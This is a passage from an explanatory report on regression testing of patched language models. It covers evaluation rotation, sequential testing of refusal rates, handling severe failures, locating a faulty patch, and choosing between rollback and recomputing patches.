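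The company will not be able to estimate *p* separately for each evaluation from its own records. At 2% per patch, it would expect only 0.4 regressions per evaluation in a year. Across all 48 evaluations, it would expect about 19, which is enough for a rough estimate of one *p* shared by all of them.

The rule assumes that one run always detects the regression. If each run has a 50% chance of detecting it, and the misses are independent, the average delay is 5.5 patches under rotation and one patch in the always-run group. The limit then rises from $8,000 to $24,000. But an evaluation with no prompts that reveal the fault will miss it however often it runs.

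The rule also assumes that damage appears all at once. To detect a gradual decline, the company might do better to add prompts to the full runs after patches 10 and 20 than to run a small evaluation more often.

### Responding to a failed test

The company should decide how to respond to each possible result before it sees the scores, when nobody has a reason to defend a particular patch. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends rules that link test results to actions such as blocking a release, ordering further review or starting an incident response.

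For most failures, the first step is to repeat the evaluation with new prompts. The company can save runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. Suppose it accepts a model that refuses 1% of harmless chemistry questions and wants to detect a rise to 10%. It tracks the ratio of how likely the results are at the 10% rate to how likely they are at the 1% rate. The ratio starts at 1, and each refusal multiplies it by 10 (10% divided by 1%), while each answer multiplies it by 0.909 (90% divided by 99%). The company confirms the regression if the ratio reaches 19 and dismisses the alarm if it falls to 1/19, which keeps the chance of either error to about 5%. Two refusals in the first 19 questions are enough to confirm the regression, and the company can dismiss the alarm if the model answers all of the first 31 questions. *AgentAssay* (2026) adapts this method to AI agents and reports 78%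 fewer trials.

Severe failures need a faster response. If a model gives usable weapons instructions even once, the company should hold the patch, or withdraw it if it is already in use, before measuring how often the failure occurs.

When a rotating evaluation fails and the company has confirmed the regression, any of the last four patches may have caused it. If the company has kept every version, it can find a single faulty patch in two extra runs by testing the middle version and then one of the others. If the score fell a little at every version, no single patch caused the regression. The company can also apply the suspect patch to a copy of the original model, as in the editing experiments, to see whether it does the same harm without the earlier patches.

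Rolling back works best when the newest patch caused the problem. The company can delete a filter or prefix, or restore the weights saved before an edit. This brings back the fault that the patch fixed, so the company has to compare the harm from that fault with the harm from the patch, and may need a temporary filter.

If patch 13 caused the regression but the company finds it only after patch 16, going back to version 12 would undo four repairs. Recomputing the other patches from the original model without patch 13 makes more sense. Recomputing is also better when the damage has built up over many patches.
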